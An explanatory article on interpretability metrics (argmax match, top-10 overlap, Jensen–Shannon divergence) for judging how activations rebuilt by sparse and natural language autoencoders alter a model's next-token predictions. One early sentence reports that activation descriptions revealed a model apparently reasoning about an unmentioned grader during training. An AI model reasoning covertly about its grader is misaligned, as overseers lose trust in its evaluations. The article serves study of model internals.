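# Argmax match, top-10 overlap and Jensen–Shannon divergence: measuring how a reconstructed activation changes a language model's next-token predictions

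## What happens when a reconstructed activation is put back into a model?

Argmax match, top-10 overlap and Jensen–Shannon divergence measure how much a language model's next-token predictions change when someone alters the model's internal state partway through its computation. They are used in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Several interpretability tools compress an internal state into a form a person can inspect, then rebuild the state from that form. The rebuilt state differs from the original, often by a good deal, and it is not obvious whether the difference affects the model's predictions. One test is to replace the original state with the rebuilt one, let the model finish its computation, and compare its predictions with the original ones.

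### From text to predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At every position in a text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

A language model computes its next-token prediction through a stack of layers. At each position the model holds a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, several thousand in larger models), and each layer adds something to that vector and passes on the sum. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *RACE* (2026) describes it as the channel through which a model's components pass information to later layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works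 on one position alone. Both begin by multiplying the vector by matrices of learned weights. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) says these matrices "read" the residual stream, while a second set "writes" the results back into it. Reading in this sense is only multiplication, so any component of the vector that a matrix maps to zero has no effect on that matrix's output.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

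After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has a row for every vocabulary token. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) applies the same multiplication to vectors from earlier layers to list the tokens with which each vector is most closely aligned. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

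### Two ways to rebuild an activation

Nobody can read an activation's 4,000 raw numbers, but they may hold information that the model's output leaves out. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used text descriptions of activations to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. To measure how much of an activation such a description captures, researchers can rebuild the activation from the description alone.

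A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation from a learned dictionary of directions. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) introduced a version for language models in which the encoder computes z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)). It subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x, multiplies the result by a matrix to get one number per dictionary entry, keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder computes x̂ = W_dec z + b, which adds up the directions of the remaining entries, each weighted by its number, and adds the offset back. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries on activations from GPT-4. Training does not label the entries, so a person or another model has to do so by looking at the texts on which they are active.

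*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts the SAE with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses ordinary English in place of the SAE's dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build the NLA from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's input vector, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, has only the model's layers up to the one under study. It processes the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus an offset turns its vector at the last token into the reconstruction. Both copies are first fine-tuned on text summaries that Claude wrote. Joint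 training then minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where h is the activation, z the explanation and AR(z) the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning with the negative squared error as its reward. This objective does not require the explanation to be true or even readable. The finished NLAs reach a fraction of variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 after the fine-tuning on summaries.

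### How close is the copy?

That fraction is one of three common geometric scores, all of which compare the activation h with the reconstruction ĥ as points in space. Squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity, h·ĥ / (‖h‖‖ĥ‖), is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. When both vectors have length 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − cosine), so each of these two scores determines the other. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) write the NLA reward as the negative of this squared error, which is 0 for a perfect copy, −2 for a perpendicular vector and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

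The fraction of variance explained (FVE) adds a baseline:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A perfect copy has an FVE of 1. A tool that always returns the mean activation scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The baseline matters because activations may share a large common component. Suppose that activations have length 1 and their mean has length 0.6. A constant guess along the mean has an average cosine of 0.6. The variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so a tool with an average cosine of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.2 and an FVE of about 0.69. If the mean had length 0.3, the same cosine would give an FVE of about 0.78. FVEs from different models or layers are therefore not directly comparable.

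That warning applies to these current values. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports 0.752 for an openly released NLA on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, measured on text like that used in training. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.807 to 0.868 for ordinary SAEs on four models of roughly a billion parameters each.

A reconstruction with an FVE of 0.75 still has a sizable error. The squared error is a quarter of the variance, so the error vector is about half as long as the typical distance between an activation and the mean. For the NLAs, whose FVEs range from 0.6 to 0.8, the error ranges from 63% to 45% of that distance.

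### Why closeness does not settle the matter

An error of that size could greatly change the model's predictions or barely affect them, depending on its direction. At the final step of the computation, an error δ changes the logits by exactly Wδ, where W is the unembedding matrix (*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, 2026). Even a large error therefore has little effect on the output if it lies along directions that W maps close to zero.

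In the toy vocabulary used earlier, the original activation sits just before the unembedding, has length 3 and produces logits of 2, 1 and 0. Two reconstructions each differ from it by an error of length 1, at right angles to the activation. One error raises the second token's logit by 1.5, and the unembedding maps the other to zero.

| | Squared error | Cosine | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
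| Original activation | 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Error raises the second token's logit | 1 | 0.95 | 2, 2.5, 0 | 0.359, 0.592, 0.049 |
| Error along a direction nothing reads | 1 | 0.95 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |

The geometric scores cannot tell the two reconstructions apart, but one of them changes the model's top prediction.

The table leaves out the rescaling that real models apply before the unembedding. The unread error lengthens the vector from 3 to about 3.16, so rescaling shrinks every logit by about 5%. This lowers the top probability from 0.665 to 0.651 but doesn't change the order of the tokens. Real models do have such directions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream have almost no direct effect on the logits, and that certain neurons write almost exclusively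 to them, which lengthens the vector.

Most tools work on a middle layer, though, where later layers also use the activation. A later attention layer may depend on a direction to which the unembedding gives almost no weight. For example, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) recounts work by Cancedda in which the activation of a text's first token lies almost entirely in the directions that the unembedding weights least. This lets later positions direct spare attention to the first token without disturbing the logits. Because a small weight can multiply a large component, such directions can also matter for prediction, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) states in its title.

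Models tolerate small changes to their middle-layer activations, but they tolerate them better along some directions than others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) describes the basic experiment for measuring this, which adds a vector of set length along a chosen direction at every token position and records how much the next-token predictions change. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) refines the experiment by rotating the activation towards the chosen direction while holding the activation's length fixed, which separates the effect of direction from that of size.

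Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that, even in two dimensions, two SAE reconstructions can have identical squared error and sparsity while each damages a coordinate that the other preserves. Which is better depends on which coordinate is needed. The proof concerns readouts fitted afresh to the reconstruction, so it does not carry over to the model's own later layers, whose weights suit the original activations and are not retrained for the reconstruction. To find out how those layers respond to a reconstruction, one has to run them on it.

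### The substitution, step by step

This procedure is a form of activation patching, a standard technique. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses it to swap internal states between a run on a clean text and a run on a corrupted one. Here, the replacement is the SAE's or NLA's reconstruction of the original activation.

1. Run the model on a text. Store the activation at the chosen layer and position, and store the next-token distribution, p. This is the original run.
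2. Pass the activation through the tool to get its reconstruction.
3. If the tool works on vectors of a standard length, stretch the reconstruction back to the length of the original activation: ‖h‖ · ĥ/‖ĥ‖.
4. Run the model on the same text again. At the chosen layer, overwrite the activation with the reconstruction and let the later layers run on. This is the substituted run, and its next-token distribution is q.
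5. Compare p and q at the same position.

Both runs process the same text. The substituted run never takes its own predicted tokens as input, so the comparison is between single predictions, and errors do not accumulate over a generated passage.

The third step, restoring the length, is easy to overlook. NLAs train on activations scaled to a standard length, and their reconstructions carry no information about the original length. In GPT-2 small, two activations entering layer 6 lie on average about 82 apart, so whatever the later layers added would swamp a vector of length 1. Restoring the length fixes this, but it also gives the reconstruction a number that did not come from the description. That number can improve the reconstruction substantially. For SPARC, an earlier SAE method that discards lengths, Ognev and colleagues got an average FVE of 0.732 across four models using each activation's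 true length, and 0.643 using one typical length per model.

Researchers can substitute reconstructed activations at one position or at all of them. Substituting at one position is the easier test, because all the other activations remain genuine and attention in the later layers can retrieve from them some of what the reconstruction lost. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the substitution changes the prediction at that position and perhaps later ones, but not earlier ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues substituted a single activation while studying how Claude models plan a rhyme. They edited an explanation to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, rebuilt the activation, restored its length and put it in at a line break. Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently ended the couplet with "mouse" when the NLA came from the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Claude Opus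 4.6 did not change its behaviour, possibly because the plan is spread over several tokens and replacing one activation leaves the rest of it in place.

When reconstructions replace the activations at every position, the later layers receive only reconstructions, and errors at earlier positions reach each prediction through attention. Ognev and colleagues test their SAEs this way, overwriting the chosen layer's activations and comparing the next-token distributions before and after. This takes little extra compute with an SAE. An NLA, however, has to write about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript much longer than ten thousand tokens.

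Either way, the experimenter has two distributions at each position, p and q, and must summarize the difference between them as a number. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the whole distributions, and also reports the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest competing logit. Of the three metrics in this report, argmax match is the share of positions at which p and q have the same most likely token. Top-10 overlap is the share of the ten most likely tokens under p that are also among the ten most likely under q. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much q differs from p over the entire vocabulary, including probability shifts that don't change the ranking.

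## What do argmax match and top-10 overlap measure, and what do they miss?

Argmax match and top-10 overlap compare how p and q rank the tokens and ignore the probabilities behind the ranking. This makes both scores easy to read, but either one can drop sharply after a tiny change in probability or stay the same after a large one.

### Argmax match and ties

The argmax of a distribution is its most likely token. Over N positions,

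argmax match = (number of positions where argmax p = argmax q) / N

For argmax match, each position scores 1 or 0. Some papers instead report the share of positions where the top token changes, which Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) call top-1 disagreement in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*. They skip one layer of a model, run the later layers as usual, and compare the 4,608 predictions with those of the intact model. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, skipping a layer changed the top token at about 13% of positions on general text, averaged over all layers except the first and last. So even with an entire layer missing, this model's argmax match averages about 87%.

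The formula assumes that each distribution has a single top token. Ties would almost never happen if computers stored logits exactly, but computers round them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range that differ by 0.1 can round to the same value, even though one token is about 11% more likely than the other.

The usual remedy for ties is to pick the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary in both runs. If the two runs break ties differently, even identical distributions can count as a mismatch. Tao and colleagues follow this rule in their corrected measurements, and they discarded results from an earlier version of their code that handled ties inconsistently. The rule is still arbitrary. Suppose tokens A and B tie in the original run, and the reconstruction makes B slightly more probable than A.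 The position counts as a match only if B comes before A in the vocabulary. A more lenient rule counts a match whenever p and q share at least one top-ranked token, and the gap between the strict and lenient rates shows how much of the score depends on ties.

Rounding inside the model can also change the top token. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) records which token a model ranks first as the continuation of each source token, leaving out source tokens the model repeats. When the same weights were run at two numeric precisions, the top token matched for only 71% of the remaining source tokens. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, because these inputs are odd and have no strong continuation. Still, if the original and substituted runs used different precisions, their top tokens would sometimes differ even with a perfect reconstruction.

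The number of positions at risk depends on the model. Tao and colleagues could not exactly reproduce their earlier counts for the small model Pythia-160M in a new computing environment, so they calculated the share of positions where rounding might have changed the outcome. It was 1.8% early in training and 31% at the end. These are upper bounds, and far fewer tokens may actually have flipped.

### Agreement with the model is different from accuracy

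Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which a model's most likely token is the one that comes next in the text. It compares q with the text, whereas argmax match compares q with p. The name alone doesn't always show which measure is meant. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists "top-1 accuracy" among its measures of how well a simplified model approximates the original, which is what argmax match is used to measure.

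The two scores constrain each other in one direction only. Accuracy can change only where the top token changes, so

|accuracy of p − accuracy of q| ≤ 1 − argmax match

If the argmax match is 95%, the substituted run's accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the original's. But two runs can have the same accuracy and rarely agree. Suppose the original run predicts 40 of 100 tokens correctly, and the substituted run predicts a different 40 correctly. Both have an accuracy of 40%, but they can agree only at the 20 positions where both are wrong.

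A reconstruction can raise accuracy while lowering argmax match, by replacing a wrong prediction with a right one. This makes the language model more accurate, but it is an error for someone studying the original activation, because the reconstruction doesn't reproduce the wrong prediction that the activation led to.

### What a changed top token costs

Argmax match has no units, so readers can understand that the top token stayed the same at nine out of ten positions without knowing what a nat is. It also shows how the substitution would affect greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs its most likely token. At a matching position, the substituted run would output the same token as the original. A different token at a mismatch would change the context for every later prediction.

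Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how one different token can change a finished answer. The paper uses grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset to compare the base model Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other developers had trained further. Zhou ran the base model and a further-trained version greedily from the same prompt until they first differed on a token that carried content. Zhou then forced one of the two candidate tokens, let the further-trained model finish the solution, and checked the answer in the text after the forced token.

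| Model that finishes the solution | Problems | Correct after its own token | Correct after the base model's token | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct version | 1,120 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 3.2 points (0.5 to 5.8) |
| Tulu Final | 1,243 | 80.9% | 78.4% | 2.5 points (0.5 to 4.5) |

One changed token therefore had a real but modest effect. The differences are net figures, so the base model's token may have made some solutions wrong and others right. That token was also a sensible alternative, since a competent language model had ranked it first. A poor reconstruction may rank a much worse token first, and may do so many times in one solution, so the loss could be larger than 3 points. But many changed tokens are probably harmless, such as a switch from "so" to "therefore", and argmax match still counts each one as a full miss.

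Argmax match also doesn't record which token replaces the original top token. In another experiment, Zhou replaced the later layers of five base models, roughly the last 40% of the network, with those of their instruction-trained versions. Zhou ran the new layers on activations from the base model and, separately, on activations from the instruction-trained model. Replacing the layers changed the top token in 48.6% of cases with the base model's activations and in 52.9% with the instruction-trained model's, so argmax match is similar for the two. But the instruction-trained model's preferred token became the top token in only 22.3% of cases with the base model's activations, compared with 51.3% with the instruction-trained model's own.

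### Published rates for replacement models

The best-known agreement figure in interpretability comes from a harder test than substituting one activation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder uses a small number of active dictionary entries to predict the output of a model's feed-forward part from its input, rather than to rebuild an activation. Each entry in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

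Ameisen and colleagues built what they call a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's outputs for every feed-forward output in an 18-layer research model, leaving attention unchanged. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million entries, the replacement model's top-ranked token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. Agreement rose with the size of the transcoder, and cross-layer transcoders did better than separate ones for each layer.

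This figure depends on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only target tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" ones. The original model is always right on these tokens, so argmax match equals accuracy. The filter also makes it hard to guess the match rate on ordinary text. Removing confident predictions lowers the score because those are easy matches, but removing wrong predictions probably raises it, since many of them occur where no token was clearly the most likely.

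The rate also depends on what input each replaced layer receives. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three set-ups. Each layer's replacement can receive the clean activation from the original model or the activation as altered by earlier replacements, or the experimenter can replace one layer at a time. A perfect replacement would score about the same in all three. Ameisen and colleagues used the second set-up for the 50% figure but had trained their transcoders only on clean activations, so errors from early layers could easily build up.

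They also built a *local* replacement model for studying individual prompts. It keeps the original run's attention patterns and rescaling factors and adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong. Its outputs on that prompt equal the original model's exactly, so its argmax match is 100% however good or bad the transcoder is.

Newer sources have not replaced the 50% figure with a better one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives about 50% for full replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, gives a "replacement score" of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This score measures how much of the traced influence on an output runs through the transcoder's dictionary entries rather than the error terms that the local replacement model adds back, so a transcoder can have a replacement score of 0.8 and a top-token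 agreement of 50%. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore class the score as a measure of reconstruction.

Top-token agreement can be higher for an easier kind of replacement. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) left the activations alone and rebuilt the unembedding matrix using an SAE trained on its rows. With their larger dictionaries, the rebuilt matrix kept the top token in 74% to 90% of cases for seven of eight models. For the eighth, Gemma-4-E2B, it did so in only 33% of cases, although the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the matrix's rows. A smaller dictionary for the same model explained less of the variance (71%) but kept the top token more often (62%).

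### Near ties and flattened predictions

Two small examples show how far argmax match can stray from the size of a change. In the first, the model has almost no preference between its top two tokens:

p = (0.30, 0.29, 0.21, 0.20)
q = (0.29, 0.30, 0.21, 0.20)

One percentage point of probability has moved from the first token to the second. The total variation distance (TV), half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, is 0.01, but argmax match is 0.

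In the second example, the model starts out confident:

p = (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02)
q = (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10)

Half of the probability has moved, so TV is 0.50, but the first token is still on top and argmax match is 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence ranks the two examples in the opposite order from argmax match, at about 0.0001 nats for the near tie and 0.149 for the flattening. Under greedy decoding, the model would still choose the same token after the flattening. If it samples from its probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it would choose a token other than the first 60% of the time instead of 10%.

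Near ties are common in real text, and they strongly affect argmax match. He and colleagues tested rebuilt matrices for three Qwen3.5 models on 10,000 passages of web text per model, and the top token stayed the same in 82% to 84% of cases. The rate was 97% to 100% where the original top token led the runner-up by at least 2 logits, which makes it at least 7.4 times as likely. Nearly all the misses therefore came from positions with a smaller lead.

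The reconstruction was no worse at those positions. He and colleagues also examined 8,009 differences between pairs of logits, sorted into four groups by the size of the original difference. The average error was similar in every group, at 0.64 to 0.71 logits. An error of that size can reverse a lead of 0.3 logits but not a lead of 3, so the share of differences that the reconstruction got roughly right (correct sign and less than 50% off) rose from 23% in the group with the smallest differences to 97% in the group with the largest.

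The same thing happens when the top token is compared with lower-ranked ones. In a test on five models, the rebuilt matrix kept the original top token ahead of the original second-ranked token in 82% of cases, ahead of the fifth-ranked token in 94%, and ahead of a token sampled from lower down in 99%. Most of the reversals that cause an argmax mismatch are therefore between closely ranked tokens.

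The argmax match rate therefore depends on the text as well as the reconstruction. Boilerplate, where the next word is usually obvious, will give a high rate, and the opening sentences of stories will give a lower one. Models also differ in how confident they are, which can distort comparisons between them. Tao and colleagues addressed this by sorting predictions into five groups according to the top token's lead over the runner-up in the intact model's logits, using the same boundaries early in training and at the end. In Pythia-160M, skipping a layer changed the top token in 29% of cases early in training and 37% at the end. The increase appeared in all five groups, so a general loss of confidence could not have produced it alone.

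### Top-10 overlap

Argmax match records nothing about how far the original top token falls. It could drop to second place or to five-thousandth. Top-10 overlap extends the comparison to a longer list. If T(p) is the set of the ten most likely tokens under p, and T(q) the same for q, then

top-10 overlap = |T(p) ∩ T(q)| / 10

where the vertical bars stand for the number of tokens in a set. With one in place of ten, the formula gives argmax match. Each position scores a multiple of 0.1, and the final figure is an average over positions.

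Some authors use the Jaccard index, which divides by the number of tokens that appear in either list:

Jaccard index = |T(p) ∩ T(q)| / |T(p) ∪ T(q)|

If the lists share eight tokens, the overlap is 0.8. Together the two lists contain twelve different tokens, so the Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67. At a single position, an overlap of O always corresponds to a Jaccard index of O / (2 − O). The conversion doesn't work for averages. If half the positions share all ten tokens and half share six, the average overlap is again 0.8, but the average Jaccard index is 0.71. If a paper reports only "top-10 similarity", readers can't tell which measure it used.

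When the tenth and eleventh tokens have the same stored logit, the top ten is not a unique set, so the experimenter again needs one tie-breaking rule for both runs. Near ties at the cutoff are harder to handle because no rule removes them. Tao and colleagues had this problem when they used the same overlap formula to compare lists of the layers most sensitive to being skipped. To check how stable the lists were, they computed them on two halves of the same text with the model unchanged. The typical overlap was only 0.80 to 0.90, because layers close to the cutoff moved in and out of the list.

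Top-10 overlap depends only on which tokens are in each top-10 list, not on their order or probabilities.

Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.97 under both p and q. The other 50,000 or so tokens share the remaining 0.03, so small differences in probability can decide which nine of them make the top 10. Say that nine tokens have a probability of 0.0011 each under p and 0.0010 under q, that another nine have 0.0010 under p and 0.0011 under q, and that all the others are less likely and unchanged. The first nine make the list under p and the second nine make it under q. The lists share only the top token, so the overlap is 0.1, although less than a tenth of a percentage point of probability has moved.

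Top-10 overlap can also fail in the opposite way, by staying high when the probabilities change greatly. Suppose p gives one token a probability of 0.91 and nine others 0.01 each, and q swaps the probabilities of the first token and one of the others. The overlap is still 1.0, because the same ten tokens are on both lists. Argmax match does detect this change, which is a good reason to report both scores.

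### How long should the list be?

The choice of ten has no mathematical basis. With a list of one token, the measure becomes argmax match and is sensitive to near ties, while with the whole vocabulary the overlap is always 1. Ideally, the list would contain only the plausible next tokens, but their number varies from position to position. "The United States of" has one plausible next token, so the rest of its top ten are unlikely tokens, whereas "She opened the box and found" may have hundreds, most of which a list of ten leaves out.

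One alternative to a fixed top 10 is to take the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least, say, 95%. In the example with the 0.97 token, this set contains only that token in both runs, so the other tokens no longer count. The sets under p and q can differ in size, so the Jaccard index is the natural way to compare them.

A longer list still misses changes in the tail, the tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens below it. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) keeps the 100 highest logits at their exact values and replaces the rest with a smooth curve fitted to their ranks. Since the leading tokens keep their logits and order, argmax match and top-10 overlap should be perfect or nearly so. Yet across four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the average TV between the true and approximated distributions was 0.06 to 0.08, meaning that 6 to 8 per cent of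 the probability had moved. Even top-100 overlap would have shown almost none of this change. With 500 exact logits, the average TV was still 0.02 to 0.04.

### Adding order and weight

Two kinds of remedy put back what top-10 overlap leaves out. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, restored the order with rank-biased overlap (RBO). It computes the overlap at every list length and averages the results, with less weight on longer lists:

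RBO = (1 − r) · (O₁ + r·O₂ + r²·O₃ + …)

Here O₁ is the overlap of the top-one lists, O₂ is the overlap of the top-two lists, and so on. The number r, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. With r = 0.9, the first ten ranks account for about 86% of the score.

RBO falls when the top two tokens change places, but it falls by the same amount whether or not the swap matters. If everything below them stays the same, O₁ is 0 and all the later overlaps are 1, so RBO equals r both for the near tie, where 1% of the probability moved, and for the reversal, where 90% did. Worse, with r = 0.9 the harmless reshuffling of low-probability tokens scores 0.51, well below the reversal's 0.90. A smaller r helps somewhat. At r = 0.5, the reshuffling scores 0.69 and the reversal 0.50.

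The other remedy weights tokens by their probability. The simplest version adds up p over the tokens that both lists share and divides by the total for the tokens in p's own list. This fixes the scraps, since the one shared token holds 99% of the list's probability. It does nothing for the reversal, where the lists are identical and the score stays at 1. To catch that, the formula has to include q as well:

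weighted overlap = Σ min(p, q) / Σ p, with both sums over the ten most likely tokens under p

For each token in the original list, this counts the smaller of its probabilities in the original and substituted runs. The table gives the scores for all four examples. For the two four-token examples, it assumes that both runs fill the rest of the list with the same tokens in the same order, all with negligible probability.

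| Example | TV | Argmax match | Top-10 overlap | RBO (r = 0.9) | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Flattening | 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Scraps reshuffled | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.999 |
| Top two reversed | 0.90 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only the weighted overlap puts the four changes in order of size. It can do this because it uses the tokens' probabilities as well as their ranking, which also makes it less simple than the other scores. Tokens outside the list still affect it only by taking probability from tokens inside the list. If the list includes the whole vocabulary, the formula becomes exactly 1 − TV, which compares the two full distributions without using rank.

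## What does Jensen–Shannon divergence measure, and why use it instead of KL divergence?

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much information a single sampled token gives about whether it came from the original or the substituted run. It is 0 when p and q are identical and has a maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, when no token is possible under both. Unlike total variation distance, JSD depends on the ratios between probabilities as well as their differences, because it is built from KL divergence.

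### From KL divergence to the midpoint

The KL divergence of p from q is

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

with the sum over every token i in the vocabulary. For each token, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the token is under p than under q, then averages these logarithms using the probabilities in p. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, traces it to Kullback and Leibler's work on discrimination, the problem of telling two statistical populations apart. In that setting each token is a piece of evidence, and KL(p, q) is the average strength of the evidence for p over q when the tokens really come from p.

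KL divergence is awkward to use because swapping p and q usually changes its value and because it has no upper limit. For any token with pᵢ above zero, log(pᵢ/qᵢ) grows without bound as qᵢ approaches zero. If qᵢ is zero for any such token, KL(p, q) is infinite.

JSD gets round both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint:

m = ½(p + q)

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

Swapping p and q leaves m unchanged, so JSD is the same in both directions. It is also always finite. The midpoint gives every token at least half the probability that p gives it, so pᵢ/mᵢ is never more than 2 and its logarithm is never more than ln 2. The same holds for q. *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (Lin, 1991) introduced a class of measures that, unlike KL divergence, stay defined when one distribution gives zero probability to a token that the other allows. Lin also proved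 bounds relating them to total variation distance.

The flattening example from the previous section, in which a confident prediction loses much of its confidence, is small enough to work through in full:

| Token | p | q | m | ½ p ln(p/m) | ½ q ln(q/m) | Contribution to JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.146 | −0.097 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 | −0.031 | 0.081 | 0.050 |
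| 3 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.115 | −0.020 | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.060 | −0.011 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.084 | 0.065 | 0.149 |

The first token lost 0.50 of probability and the second gained only 0.25, but they contribute almost equally to the divergence because the second became six times as likely, while the first's probability fell by a little more than half.

No token's contribution to JSD is negative, so a token can meaningfully account for, say, a third of the total. Shares of KL divergence don't work this way because a token's contribution can be negative. Here KL(p, q) is 0.551 nats, of which the first token contributes 0.730 and the other three together contribute −0.179. In the other direction, KL(q, p) is 0.754 nats.

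### What one token gives away

An equivalent formula uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

In the example, this is 1.003 − 0.214 − 0.640 = 0.149. A mixture of two different distributions is more uncertain than the two are on average, and JSD is the difference.

To interpret the extra uncertainty, suppose someone flips a fair coin and samples a token from the original run on heads or the substituted run on tails. An observer who knows p and q sees the token but not the coin. Before seeing the token, the observer has one bit of uncertainty about which run it came from. In the example, token 1 has a 69% chance of having come from the original run, while each of the other three has an 83% to 87% chance of having come from the substituted run. Seeing the token removes 0.214 bits of uncertainty on average, which is the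 JSD in bits. An observer who always guesses the likelier run is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% without the token.

JSD reaches its maximum of one bit when a single token is always enough to identify which run it came from. When JSD is just above zero, one token provides almost no information about its source, though many tokens drawn from the same position would eventually be enough to tell the runs apart.

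### Nats, bits and square roots

The reported value of JSD depends on the logarithm base and on whether the square root is taken. For the flattening example, JSD is 0.149 with natural logarithms (nats) and 0.214 with base-2 logarithms (bits). Some authors report the square root, often called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.386 with natural logarithms and 0.463 with base 2.

Taking the square root of JSD gives a true distance because the result obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced this distance, apart from a constant factor. JSD itself breaks the rule. Take one distribution that is certain of "yes", one that is certain of "no", and one that is evenly split. The two certain distributions have a JSD of 0.693, but each is only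 0.216 from the even split, so the detour adds up to 0.432. With square roots, the direct route is 0.833 and the detour is 0.929.

The square root of JSD satisfies the triangle inequality, which is useful for comparing several reconstructions of one activation. If the first reconstruction's predictions are 0.10 from the original predictions on the square-root scale, and the second's are 0.05 from the first's, then the second's are between 0.05 and 0.15 from the original predictions. Raw JSD values can't be added and subtracted in this way to get bounds.

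The versions are easy to confuse when using software. The function *jensenshannon* in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root of the JSD and uses natural logarithms unless the user chooses another base. It returns 0.386 for the flattening example. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* gave a small Qwen model 32 maths word problems, with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and reports an average JSD of 0.3865 nats between its predictions for the first token of the answer. Anyone who mistook SciPy's output for a JSD in nats would think the flattening had as large an effect as the reasoning prompt, when its JSD is less than 40% as large.

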